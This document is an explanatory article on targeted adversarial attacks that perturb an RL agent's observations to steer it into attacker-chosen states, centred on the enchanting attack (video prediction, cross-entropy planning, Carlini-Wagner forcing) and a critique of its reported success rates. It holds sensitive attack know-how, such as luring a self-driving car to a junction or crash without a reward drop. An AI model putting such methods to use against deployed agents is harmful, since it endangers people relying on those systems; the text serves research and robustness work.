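# Targeted attacks that lure reinforcement learning agents into chosen states

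## What does it mean to lure an agent, and what must the attacker control?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such agents play video games, move robot arms and drive cars. Since 2017, researchers have shown that an attacker can make a trained agent fail, and sometimes make it do what the attacker wants, by slightly altering what it perceives. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a state, goal or behavior and feeds the agent, called the victim, false inputs that steer it toward that target. The attack does not change the parameters the victim learned in training.

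### The agent and its task

Suppose a neural network, the driving agent, controls a car in a city. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which consists of the car's true position and speed, the road, and the other traffic. The agent takes an action $a$ (brake, accelerate, steer left), the world moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward. The reward is +1 for every step of safe progress towards the destination and −100 for a crash, which ends the trip.

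Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process $(S, A, R, p, \gamma)$, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the reward function, the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps what it perceives to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return, the total reward over an episode (here, one trip), usually with later rewards weighted down: $G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$.

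The agent chooses its actions from an observation, such as a camera image or a GPS reading, rather than from the state itself, and the observation can be wrong. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that misjudges its position and hits a wall. In the paper's formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, an attacker $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a permitted set $B(s)$ around it. The victim then acts on the false state, following $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, but the environment transitions from the true state.

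Only the car's own actions move it, so the attacker must reach the wanted outcome through those actions. At each step, the attacker can choose from the forceable action set, which contains the actions that some permitted perturbation of the input can bring about. The permitted perturbations usually form a box, meaning that no number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget.

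### How to compute a misleading input

An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from an ordinary one but makes a neural network give a wrong output. Researchers first found such examples for image classifiers, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed them to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. A linear unit computes a weighted sum over $n$ inputs. If an attacker shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Tiny shifts therefore add up when there are many inputs. A typical game-playing agent takes in 28,224 pixel values at once, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 increases such a sum by about 28 times the average weight size.

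For an agent, actions take the place of the classifier's labels. To force an action $a^\dagger$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that makes $a^\dagger$ the victim's preferred action:

$$\min_\delta \; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = a^\dagger, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $C$ gives the victim's preferred action and $D$ measures distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the problem in this form for classifiers. The constraint is hard to optimize directly because $C$ jumps from one action to another, so practical methods replace it with a smooth loss.

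The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, $x' = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, a^\dagger))$, where the loss $J$ falls as the network gives more weight to $a^\dagger$. It needs only one gradient computation and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, $\epsilon$. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin et al., 2016) instead takes many small steps, clips the total change at $\epsilon$, and aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Iterating usually finds better perturbations than the single step.

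Carlini and Wagner's own method minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, with

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne a^\dagger} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_{a^\dagger},\; -\kappa\big)$$

where $Z$ holds the network's raw scores. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ reaches zero once $a^\dagger$ has the top score, and a larger $\kappa$ demands a margin. The constant $c$ trades the size of the change against success, and the attacker searches for the smallest $c$ that works. The perturbations come out very small, but they take time. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of $f$, they tried 20 values of $c$ per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each. A car that must act several times a second leaves little room for that.

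### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack on an agent aims only to lower its return. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) described the first attack on trained agents at test time, which was untargeted. Huang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with three learning algorithms, then applied the gradient sign method to every input to make the agent's preferred action less likely. In many cases, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. To show how small this change is, they point out that the altered images are identical to the originals when stored at 8 bits per pixel. This also means that a perturbation of this size could not pass through an ordinary 8-bit camera feed, so the attacker would have to write to the network's input directly.

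In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used the name "uniform attack" for an attack that perturbs every time step alike, and thought it crude. In Pong, a wrong move matters when the ball is near the paddle but hardly at all when it is far away. They also pointed out that each action affects what the agent sees next, so an attacker can plan a sequence of wrong actions that leads the agent to a chosen state.

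Forcing a particular wrong output takes more distortion than causing any wrong output. On images of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner needed an average distortion of 1.94 (in Euclidean distance) to reach the easiest wrong label and 6.03 to reach the hardest. An untargeted attacker needs only the easiest wrong output, but an attacker who wants the car in a certain street has to cause whichever action the route requires, however much distortion that takes.

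How much more the attacker needs depends on the target. Forcing a single action at a single moment requires the least, because the attacker only has to know how the victim reacts to one input. If the controls are continuous, the target is a range. *SEBA* (2025), an attack on agents that act from images, succeeds when one chosen component of the action, on a scale from −1 to 1, falls in a chosen interval.

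To lure an agent into a target state, the attacker chooses the state and a horizon $H$, the number of steps within which the victim should reach it by any route. The attacker must be able to force the victim's actions and must also know which actions lead to the target. This requires a simulator or a dynamics model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack pursues this goal using a video prediction model and a planner.

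A target policy prescribes an action in every state the victim may meet, so the attacker has nothing to plan during the attack. However, the attacker needs such a policy, or recordings of one, and has to force each of the victim's actions throughout the attack. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) consider targeting a policy more general than targeting one action or one state, since a suitable policy could drive the car anywhere.

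Finally, the attacker may choose a new reward, say one point for every minute that the car blocks a certain junction, without knowing which behaviour earns it. The attacker then faces a reinforcement learning problem in which the moves are perturbations and the victim is part of the environment. The other kinds of target are special cases of this one. A target state can be expressed as a reward for being at a given place at step $H$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) proved that matching a target policy amounts to maximising a suitable reward, for a broad class of measures of the mismatch between two policies. This more general approach requires more trial runs.

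### Why the victim's return is a poor gauge

Suppose the car's trip takes 300 steps, for an undiscounted return of 300, and two routes take equally long. An attacker steers the car onto the route that passes a certain junction and stops it there for five steps, blocking traffic. The victim loses five points out of 300. Yamabe and colleagues describe similar cases, neither involving an accident, in which a car slows down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion or drives to a shop that pays the attacker.

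Now suppose the attacker wants the victim to crash at the junction, 250 steps into the trip. Until then the victim collects 250 points, exactly as it would have done unattacked, so someone watching its reward would have no warning. Discounting also reduces the crash's effect on the return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return from the start of the trip is about 84, against 95 for a trip without incident, a fall of about 12 per cent.

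It is just as easy to make the reverse error and mistake a low return for a successful lure. If the perturbations make the car hit a lamp post after ten steps, the undiscounted return is −90. That would be an excellent result for an untargeted attack, but an attacker who wanted the car at the junction has failed.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAT* that reward is too generic a measure when safety depends on precise behaviour. A successful attack may even raise the return. Hussenot and colleagues chose target policies that scored higher than their victims, so that a rising score would show that the victim was following the target policy. They also warn against measuring success by counting forced actions, because a victim can take the targeted action at most time steps and still not behave as the target policy would. One missed turn is enough to keep the car from the attacker's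 chosen destination, so a test of a lure has to check whether the car arrived there.

### What the attacker alters

Most published attacks on agents interfere with what the agent perceives, according to a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest assumption is that the attacker can add a perturbation to each observation between the sensor and the network. The perturbation limits in these studies are hard to compare because the inputs are scaled differently. Yamabe and colleagues allow an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, compared with 0.001 in the uniform attack, but their inputs are robot measurements scaled to unit variance, so each measurement can change by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

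An attacker without access to the electronics can instead change the physical scene, for example by painting the road, as Huang and colleagues suggested. The camera still works correctly, but it records something misleading. However, the same painted pattern must work in every frame where it appears, and changes in light and viewpoint can weaken its effect.

Other attacks change the environment's dynamics or the agent's actions rather than its observations. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses adversarial methods to disturb the dynamics, so the agent sees correctly but its actions have different effects than before, like steering a car on an oily road. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), the attacker changes the commands on their way to the actuators, so it doesn't need to fool the network.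 The attacking policy needed only the victim's actions as input, and it did better with those alone than with the victim's state as well.

An attacker with access to training can also make the agent learn a target policy by altering its rewards, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues showed in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) instead uses a doctored simulator to plant a hidden trigger in the agent. The attacks described here act on agents that have already finished training.

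Attacks on the input stream also differ in which frames the attacker must be able to change. A single frame of a game does not show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents commonly store the last four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, and feed the whole stack to the network. The uniform attack perturbs the whole stack. Each frame stays in the stack for four steps, so an attacker who does this at every step also changes images that the agent has already stored. Hussenot and colleagues object that this requires write access to the agent's memory, and that someone who has tampered with a camera can alter only the newest frame.

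That leaves the attacker 7,056 of the 28,224 pixel values to change. By the linear estimate above, the same $\epsilon$ of 0.001 then shifts a sum by about 7 average weights instead of 28. The three older frames also still contain whatever the attacker added earlier to force past actions. Success rates from whole-stack attacks therefore probably overstate how well an attacker at the sensor would do.

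### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the victim's network and can compute its gradients. "Black-box" covers several weaker kinds of access. Yamabe and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees the victim's inputs and the actions that follow, and they call an attacker who sees only the inputs "no-box". In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the black-box attacker knows nothing about the victim's internals but can train a substitute agent in the same environment, perhaps with a different algorithm. The attacker then computes perturbations on the substitute, hoping they will also work on the victim.

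Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a substitute agent still lowered the victim's return considerably in most games. These perturbations were less effective than ones computed on the victim itself, and they weakened further when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. But almost any wrong action can lower the return, while a lure requires the victim to take the specific wrong action that the perturbation induced in the substitute. The experiments did not test whether specific actions transfer in this way.

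In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker prepares using only recordings of the task done safely, which may come from a different controller, and never queries the victim. But the attacker still reads every observation as it arrives and changes it before the victim acts.

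## How does the enchanting attack work?

The enchanting attack tries to bring a trained agent to a target state $s_g$ in $H$ steps. Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 and tried it on agents playing the Atari games Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. Hussenot and colleagues credit it as the first targeted attack on a trained agent.

The attack separates planning the victim's actions from making the victim take them. The attacker first plans a sequence of actions that would lead from the current state to the target, assuming full control of the victim. The attacker then perturbs the victim's input so that the victim chooses the first action in the sequence. After the game advances by one step, the attacker looks at the new frame and repeats the procedure. For example, an attacker who wants a car to reach a certain junction might plan "left, straight, straight", make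 the car turn left, check where it is, and plan again.

### Predicting frames from actions

An attacker cannot rewind a game in progress to try out different actions, so planning requires a model of what each action would do. Lin and colleagues based theirs on a network that Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015) described in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*. It takes the last four frames and one action, and it outputs a picture of the next frame. (A second version reads one frame at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones.)

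An encoder, made of four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, compresses the four colour frames from 403,200 numbers into a vector $h$ of 2,048 features. A middle layer combines these features with the action, and a decoder expands the result into a full frame of 210 by 160 pixels. The action enters as a one-hot vector $a$, which has a 1 in the position of the chosen action and 0 everywhere else. The middle layer computes

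$$h' = W^{dec}\,(W^{enc}h \odot W^{a}a) + b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Because $a$ is one-hot, $W^{a}a$ picks out a single column of $W^{a}$, which holds 2,048 multipliers for that action. They strengthen some combinations of image features and weaken others, so "left" and "right" produce different next frames from the same picture. A separate full weight matrix for every action would also achieve this. With 18 actions, the most that any of these games offers, it would take about 75 million weights, compared with about 8.4 million for the factored version.

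For each game, Oh and colleagues recorded about 500,000 training frames while a trained agent played, replacing its choice with a random action 30 per cent of the time. The random moves are useful to an attacker, because a model trained only on good play would have little basis for predicting what follows a bad move. Training minimises the squared pixel error over $K$ predicted steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_i\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\hat{x}^{(i)}_{t+k}-x^{(i)}_{t+k}\big\|^2$$

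Here $x$ is a real frame, $\hat{x}$ is a predicted frame, and $i$ indexes the recorded episodes. Oh and colleagues trained first with $K=1$, then with $K=3$, and finally with $K=5$. When $K$ is above 1, the network receives its own predicted frames as input, so training also penalises small mistakes that grow into larger ones. Lin and colleagues label the training data "unlabeled video" in a diagram. The recordings don't have to include rewards, but they must include the player's actions, because the network takes an action as input.

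The network predicts one step per call. To look $H$ steps ahead, the attacker feeds each predicted frame back in together with the next planned action. Lin and colleagues write the outcome of this chain as

$$s^{M}_{t+H} = M(s_t, A_{t:t+H})$$

where $M$ is the prediction model and $A_{t:t+H}$ is the sequence of $H$ actions that starts at step $t$. They score a sequence by the Euclidean distance between the predicted final frame and the target:

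$$D(s_g, s^{M}_{t+H}) = \big\|s_g - s^{M}_{t+H}\big\|_2$$

The "states" in these formulas are images, so the attacker has to specify the target as a picture.

### How far ahead the predictions hold

Oh and colleagues judged the predicted videos reasonable for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game. They also show how a small error can make later predictions wrong. In one sequence, a character moves along a corridor, and by the fourth frame the version with a memory has misplaced it by one or two pixels. The real character has reached a crossroads and turns upwards, but the predicted one is still inside the corridor, where it cannot turn, so it keeps moving right. After that, the predicted and real games have little in common.

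Some events are hard to predict even a short time ahead. In Seaquest, new objects enter at random from the left or right. The model generates plausible objects, but they do not match the ones that appear in the game. Lin and colleagues attribute their attack's weaker results on Seaquest and Chopper Command to random enemies like these. The model also often omits small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders, because a missing bullet adds very little to the squared error during training.

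The same weakness affects the attacker's distance $D$, which also adds up differences over all pixels. Oh and colleagues compared their networks with one that ignored the action. It failed to predict the object that the player controls, but that object covers so little of the screen that the network's squared error was not much worse in most games. An attacker usually cares about that object. If the rest of the screen changes a lot, a plan that puts the victim in the wrong place can score better than one that puts it in the right place, because the planner ranks plans only by $D$. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) makes this point about newer planners of the same type, which also rank plans only by their distance to the goal. Lin and colleagues note that other distance measures could replace theirs.

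In a test with more encouraging results for an attacker, Oh and colleagues had a trained agent play on predicted frames instead of real ones. When they reset the prediction to the true frames every few steps, the agent scored almost as well as it did in the real game. With 100 steps between resets, it still did much better than random play in three of the five games.

### Searching for a sequence of actions

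In a game with six actions there are 7,776 possible sequences of five steps, few enough to try them all. For forty steps there are about $10^{31}$. Lin and colleagues therefore search by sampling, using the cross-entropy method. It keeps a separate categorical distribution for each future step, which is simply a list of probabilities, one per action. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions from the current distributions.
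2. Predict the final frame for each sequence and compute its distance to the target.
3. Keep the 400 sequences with the smallest distances.
4. Set each action's probability at each step to its share among those 400.
5. Draw again from the new distributions.

The paper sets $N=2000$, $K=400$ and $J=5$. It does not define $J$, but the context implies that it is the number of rounds. After the last round, the attacker picks as its plan the sampled sequence whose predicted final frame is closest to the target.

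A toy version of Pong shows how the distributions shift. The paddle starts at height 0, each action moves it up (U) or down (D) by 1, and the attacker wants it at height 3 after three steps. Only UUU gets there. Suppose the attacker draws six sequences per round and keeps the best three. At the start, both actions have probability 1/2 at every step, and the first draw gives:

| Sequence | Final height | Distance to target | Kept? |
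|---|---|---|---|
| UUD | 1 | 2 | yes |
| UDU | 1 | 2 | yes |
| DUU | 1 | 2 | yes |
| DDU | −1 | 4 | no |
| DUD | −1 | 4 | no |
| DDD | −3 | 6 | no |

None of the six reaches the target. But two of the three kept sequences go up at each of the three steps, so the probability of U rises to 2/3 at each step. The chance of drawing UUU rises from 1/8 to $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, or about 30 per cent. Suppose the second draw gives UUU, UUU, UUD, UDD, DUD and DDU. The best three are both copies of UUU and the UUD. The probability of U becomes 1 at the first two steps and 2/3 at the third, so the chance of drawing UUU is now 2/3. The attacker has found the plan and forces its first action, U.

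The example also shows that once the probability of U reaches 1, the search can never draw D at that step again, even if D was the better choice. This happens easily when only three sequences are kept, but is much less likely with 400, because all of them would need to have U at that step.

The method has a separate distribution for each step, so it can't represent a choice such as "pass the obstacle on the left or on the right". If half of the kept sequences steer left twice and half steer right twice, the new distributions will also produce left-then-right, which may hit the obstacle. Using the best sampled sequence as the final plan, rather than the most probable action at each step, protects the plan from such mixtures.

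The distributions are categorical because Atari games have a fixed list of actions. For continuous controls, such as a steering angle, planners commonly use a normal distribution and refit its mean and covariance to the best samples, as in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). Later attacks on simulated robots also plan with a learned model, but the model predicts physical measurements instead of pictures.

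### Forcing the first action

The attacker now has to make the victim take the first planned action. If the victim would choose it anyway, no perturbation is necessary. Otherwise, Lin and colleagues use Carlini and Wagner's method to find a perturbation that makes the victim choose it. They measure the perturbation by its largest change to any pixel and stop the optimiser when this falls below 0.007, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This is just under two of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Some of the perturbation could therefore survive storage at 8 bits, unlike the perturbations of 0.001 in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

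The fast gradient sign method is a poor fit for this job, though it would be much quicker. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin tested it in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (2019), an early version of their CopyCAT paper. They attacked agents playing Space Invaders and HERO, trying to make them take the actions a second, better agent would have taken. The method's single gradient step could stop the victim from taking its preferred action but wasn't accurate enough to make it take a particular one. Methods that take several steps did better.

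How reliably the attacker can force an action also depends on how the victim uses its scores to choose one. Lin and colleagues attacked agents trained with two algorithms, DQN and A3C. A DQN agent estimates the return of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate, so the attacker only has to make the planned action's estimate the highest. An A3C agent outputs a probability for each action. If it samples its action from these probabilities, it may still choose a different one even when the perturbation has made the planned action the most probable. The attacker would then need a wide margin between the planned action's score and the others, which is set by $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's loss.

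Forcing is the only part of the attack that uses the victim's network, because the optimiser needs that network's gradients. Lin and colleagues trained the prediction model without any information from the victim. An attacker could therefore train the model in advance, on recordings of somebody else playing, and reuse it against any agent that plays the same game.

The planner's drawback is that it assumes the victim can be made to take any action at every step, when the set of forceable actions may be smaller. A plan may therefore depend on an action that no perturbation below 0.007 can cause. The planner also can't favor a route on which the victim would take most of the actions anyway, which would need fewer perturbations.

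### Why the attacker plans again at every step

After the victim acts, Lin and colleagues discard the rest of the plan and search again from the new state, so that one failed perturbation does not ruin the attack.

In the toy Pong game, the target is still at height 3, but the attacker now has five steps to reach it. The attacker needs four moves up and one down, and plans UUUUD. The first perturbation fails and the paddle moves down to −1. If the attacker continued with the old plan, the remaining UUUD would leave the paddle at height 1. A new search from −1 finds UUUU, which reaches 3 on time but leaves no spare move. After a second failure, no plan can reach the target in the remaining steps. Replanning also doesn't help if the route depends on an action outside the forceable set, since the new plan may require the same action.

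Replanning also limits the damage from bad predictions. Each search starts from the frames the game actually produced, so earlier prediction errors do not carry over. The first plan must predict all $H$ steps, the next only $H-1$, and the last only one, so the attacker's predictions become more reliable as the victim approaches the target. An early mistake can still take the victim to a state from which it cannot reach the target.

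### The cost of one step

In each of the five rounds, the attacker predicts $H$ frames for each of 2,000 sequences. Choosing a single action therefore takes

$$5 \times 2{,}000 \times H = 10{,}000\,H$$

frame predictions. With a horizon of 40 that is 400,000, and with 120, the longest horizon Lin and colleagues tried, it is 1.2 million. If the horizon shrinks by one with every step, a complete lure of 40 steps takes 8.2 million predictions, about 20 times as many as a single plan made at the start.

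Atari agents usually choose an action 15 times a second, which leaves 67 milliseconds per decision. A graphics processor can process the 2,000 sequences in a round in parallel, but it must predict their 40 steps one after another, and the five rounds must also run in order. To plan in time, it would have to predict 200 batches of 2,000 frames, each in a third of a millisecond. The delay didn't affect the experiments, because a game emulator pauses until it receives the next action. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) study the more realistic case, using versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and other games that keep running while a planner deliberates. In such games, the victim would keep acting on clean observations while the attacker planned, and each plan would start from a state the victim had already left.

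Critics have focused on the perturbation rather than the planning. Hussenot and colleagues call Carlini and Wagner's method a "heavy optimization scheme" that is generally not feasible in real time. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) make the same objection in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* and measure how much time an attacker has. With Pong running at 60 frames a second, about 16 milliseconds remain per frame after the DQN victim computes and carries out its action. A single-gradient attack took 1.3 milliseconds on their hardware, so about 12 gradient steps would fit. At that rate, the 10,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner ran for each value of $c$ would take 13 seconds. Lin and colleagues' early stopping presumably shortens this a great deal, but the time would have to fall about a thousandfold to fit within a frame.

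Tekgul and colleagues also object that iterative attacks must query the victim repeatedly and reset the environment. This objection applies less to the enchanting attack, because an attacker who has a copy of the victim's network can query the copy instead, and the prediction model makes resets unnecessary.

### What faster world models change

Researchers have since found ways to do this kind of planning with much less computation, for agents that pursue their own goals. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) reports that a growing number of researchers have moved from predicting pixels to latent world models, which compress each image into a short vector and predict the next vector. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built one called *LeWorldModel*, which solves almost the same planning problem as the enchanting attack. It uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions that minimise $\|\hat{z}_H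 - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the predicted final vector and the vector of a goal image. The model learns from recorded frames and actions, without rewards, and the recordings need not show skilled play. An attacker could therefore train it on the same kind of data as Oh and colleagues' network. *LeWorldModel* has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on a large pretrained vision network. *UniJEPA* (2026), a related model, plans up to tens of times faster than models that generate video.

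*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) predicts the final vector from a whole sequence of actions in one network call instead of step by step. An attacker would therefore need 10,000 predictions per step at any horizon, instead of 10,000 times $H$. Prediction errors also grew more slowly with the horizon, because the network no longer builds on its own earlier predictions. In the paper's benchmark on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, prediction time fell from 19.7 to 4.1 seconds. Total planning time only halved, from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds, because encoding images, scoring candidates and other processing still took about 12 seconds.

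Newer planners also use fewer samples. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) draws 300 sequences per round in one experiment and only 120 in a single round in another, 83 times fewer than Lin and colleagues' 10,000. But the planner in the second experiment assumes straight-line movement, so it has only one action to choose. A lure of 40 separate button presses would need a wider search.

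The planner in *Valdi* (2026) comes closest to the speed an attacker needs. It runs the cross-entropy method more than ten times a second on one RTX 4080, looking 15 steps ahead. It scores plans by expected reward, but an attacker could score them by distance to a target state instead. Part of the speed comes from planning actions in groups of three, which lets the agent act more than 30 times a second. An attacker who did the same could not replan after every action and might notice a failed perturbation two steps late.

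Planning over long horizons remains difficult. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) reported in October that their model *LeWAM* plans 32.3 times faster than earlier latent models and reaches goals 100 steps away 46.2 per cent of the time, up from 10.9 per cent. LeWAM has full control of the agent's actions, which the enchanting attack assumes when planning but does not have.

A faster world model does not speed up the forcing step, which still needs gradients through the victim's network for every new observation. *CIVA* (2026), an attack on agents that have their own world model, allows only a few gradient steps per observation. Its perturbation limit is much larger, at 24 of the 255 brightness levels compared with just under two for Lin and colleagues. It is also designed only to degrade the victim's performance, not to force a chosen action.

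## How often does the enchanting attack succeed, and what do its success rates measure?

Lin and colleagues tested the enchanting attack on agents trained with DQN and with A3C in each of the five Atari games. They worried that choosing target states by hand would bias the results, so they generated them at random. A trial ran as follows:

1. The victim plays undisturbed for $t$ steps, and the experimenters save a snapshot of the game.
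2. They play $H$ random actions from there. The state in which the game ends up becomes the target.
3. They restore the snapshot and run the attack on the victim for $H$ steps.
4. They compare the final frame with the target frame and count a success if the two are close enough.

The experiments used ten starting points per game, spaced evenly from the first step to 90% of the way through an average episode, so that no single stage of the game would dominate. From each starting point, they tested horizons of 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 steps. Across five games and two training algorithms, that makes 900 combinations.

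### The published figures

The attack succeeded in more than 70 per cent of trials in Ms. Pacman, Pong and Qbert at horizons under 40 steps. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command. The longest horizon tested below 40 steps was 20. At the usual 15 decisions a second, 20 steps last 1.3 seconds and 40 steps last 2.7 seconds. It is unclear whether the 70 per cent figure also holds at 40 steps, because Lin and colleagues describe reaching targets "in 40 steps" in their conclusion. They plot success rates up to 120 steps but give no numbers for the longer horizons in the text.

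In their abstract, Lin and colleagues give the success rate as "more than 70%" right after mentioning five games, without adding that it held in only three of them and only at short horizons. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, repeats the figure without these limits and applies it to both attacks in Lin and colleagues' paper. However, they measured their other attack, which perturbs only selected time steps to lower the return, by how much reward the agent lost. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the horizon curves.

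It is also unclear how many trials each rate is based on. If Lin and colleagues ran one trial per starting point, each rate for a given game, algorithm and horizon comes from ten trials, and "more than 70 per cent" means at least eight successes. Eight successes in ten trials give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 to 97 per cent for the true rate, whereas 80 in 100 would give 71 to 87 per cent.

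The random enemies that Lin and colleagues blame for the lower success rates in Seaquest and Chopper Command are probably random only to someone watching the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a study of how researchers test agents on Atari games, points out that almost all of these games are deterministic in the emulator, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same outcome. An attacker with a copy of the emulator could try thousands of action sequences from a saved state and see where the enemies would appear. The lower rates therefore don't show that agents in these two games are hard to steer. Lin and colleagues were already saving and restoring snapshots, so they could have checked by planning with the emulator instead of the video model. Any remaining failures would have come from the search for a sequence of actions or from failing to make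 the agent follow it.

### What counts as reaching the target

Lin and colleagues count a trial as a success if

$$\frac{\|s_g - s_{t+H}\|_2}{c} \le 1$$

where $s_g$ is the target frame, $s_{t+H}$ is the frame the victim actually reached, and the constant $c$ is "given by the image resolution". They do not state the value of $c$ or the scale of the pixel values in this comparison. For the victim's frames of 84 by 84 pixels, $c$ could be 84 or the total number of pixels, 7,056. The pixel values could run from 0 to 1, as they do in the network's input, or from 0 to 255, as they do in an ordinary image file.

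The choice of pixel scale matters a great deal. Suppose two frames are identical except that one 4-by-4-pixel sprite is in the wrong place. The 16 pixels where it should be and the 16 where it is now each differ by 200 grey levels between the frames. The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{32 \times 200^2} \approx 1{,}131$ on the 0–255 scale and 4.4 on the 0–1 scale.

| Pixel values | Divisor $c$ | Largest possible distance | What a tolerance of 1 permits | Distance for the misplaced sprite |
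|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 84 | 1 | any two frames | 0.05 (pass) |
| 0 to 1 | 7,056 | 0.01 | any two frames | 0.0006 (pass) |
| 0 to 255 | 84 | 255 | a typical difference of 1 grey level per pixel | 13.5 (fail) |
| 0 to 255 | 7,056 | 3.04 | a typical difference of 84 grey levels per pixel | 0.16 (pass) |

("Typical difference" means the root mean square over all pixels.)

On the 0–1 scale, even an all-black frame counts as a match for an all-white one, so every trial would succeed. Lin and colleagues report failures, so they can't have compared single frames this way. That leaves the 0–255 scale, where one divisor makes the test much stricter than the other.

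Neither rule fits the published results well. Dividing by 84 requires an almost perfect match. If the sprite is one pixel out of place, eight pixels differ and the normalised distance is 6.7, which fails the test. A success rate above 70 per cent would be extraordinary under this rule, since every ghost in Ms. Pacman would have to be in the right place to the pixel. Dividing by 7,056 allows 1,244 pixels, or 18 per cent of the screen, to be wrong by 200 levels each, so nearly forty such sprites could be in the wrong place at once. Almost any two frames from the same stage of a game would then match, and failures would be rare unless much of the background had changed.

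Under both rules, the distance also poorly measures how badly the attacker missed, because once the sprite no longer overlaps its correct position, the distance is the same whether the sprite is five pixels away or fifty.

If Lin and colleagues used the strict rule, random timing may have caused some of their trials to fail. They ran the games in OpenAI's Gym, which can make each action last a random number of frames, and they do not say whether they left this feature on. If an action lasts 2, 3 or 4 frames with equal probability, two runs of the same 40 actions typically end about 7 frames apart. Even an attacker who could force the exact sequence of actions that produced the target would then often miss it. Replaying the original sequence a few times would have shown how large this effect was.

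### Would the victim have arrived anyway?

Lin and colleagues report no baseline for how often the victim would have ended within the tolerance without an attack.

This matters most at short horizons, because the game has had little time to diverge. At a horizon of one step, the target is the frame that follows a single random action. Pong's six actions produce only three paddle movements (up, down and none), so in one trial out of three the random action moves the paddle exactly as the victim's own choice would, and the victim reaches the target without any perturbation. In the other trials, the target differs from the frame the victim would reach unperturbed by only one step of paddle movement, which a lax tolerance would count as a match.

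Games also have pauses during which the player's actions have no effect. Oh and colleagues found that Freeway, which is not one of the five games, has a nine-step pause at the start of each new stage. If both the starting point and the target fall within such a pause, every trial succeeds. One of the ten starting points is the first step of the game, where such pauses are common.

As the horizon grows, the victim's own path and the random path drift apart, and the baseline should fall. A success rate that falls with the horizon could therefore have two causes. The attack may be getting harder, as Lin and colleagues expected, or fewer trials may be succeeding by themselves. Suppose the attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the victim would have arrived unaided in 60 per cent of trials, and the attack spoils none of these, then the attacker redirected the victim in only half of the remaining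 ones:

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.50$$

With a baseline of 5 per cent, the same calculation gives 79 per cent.

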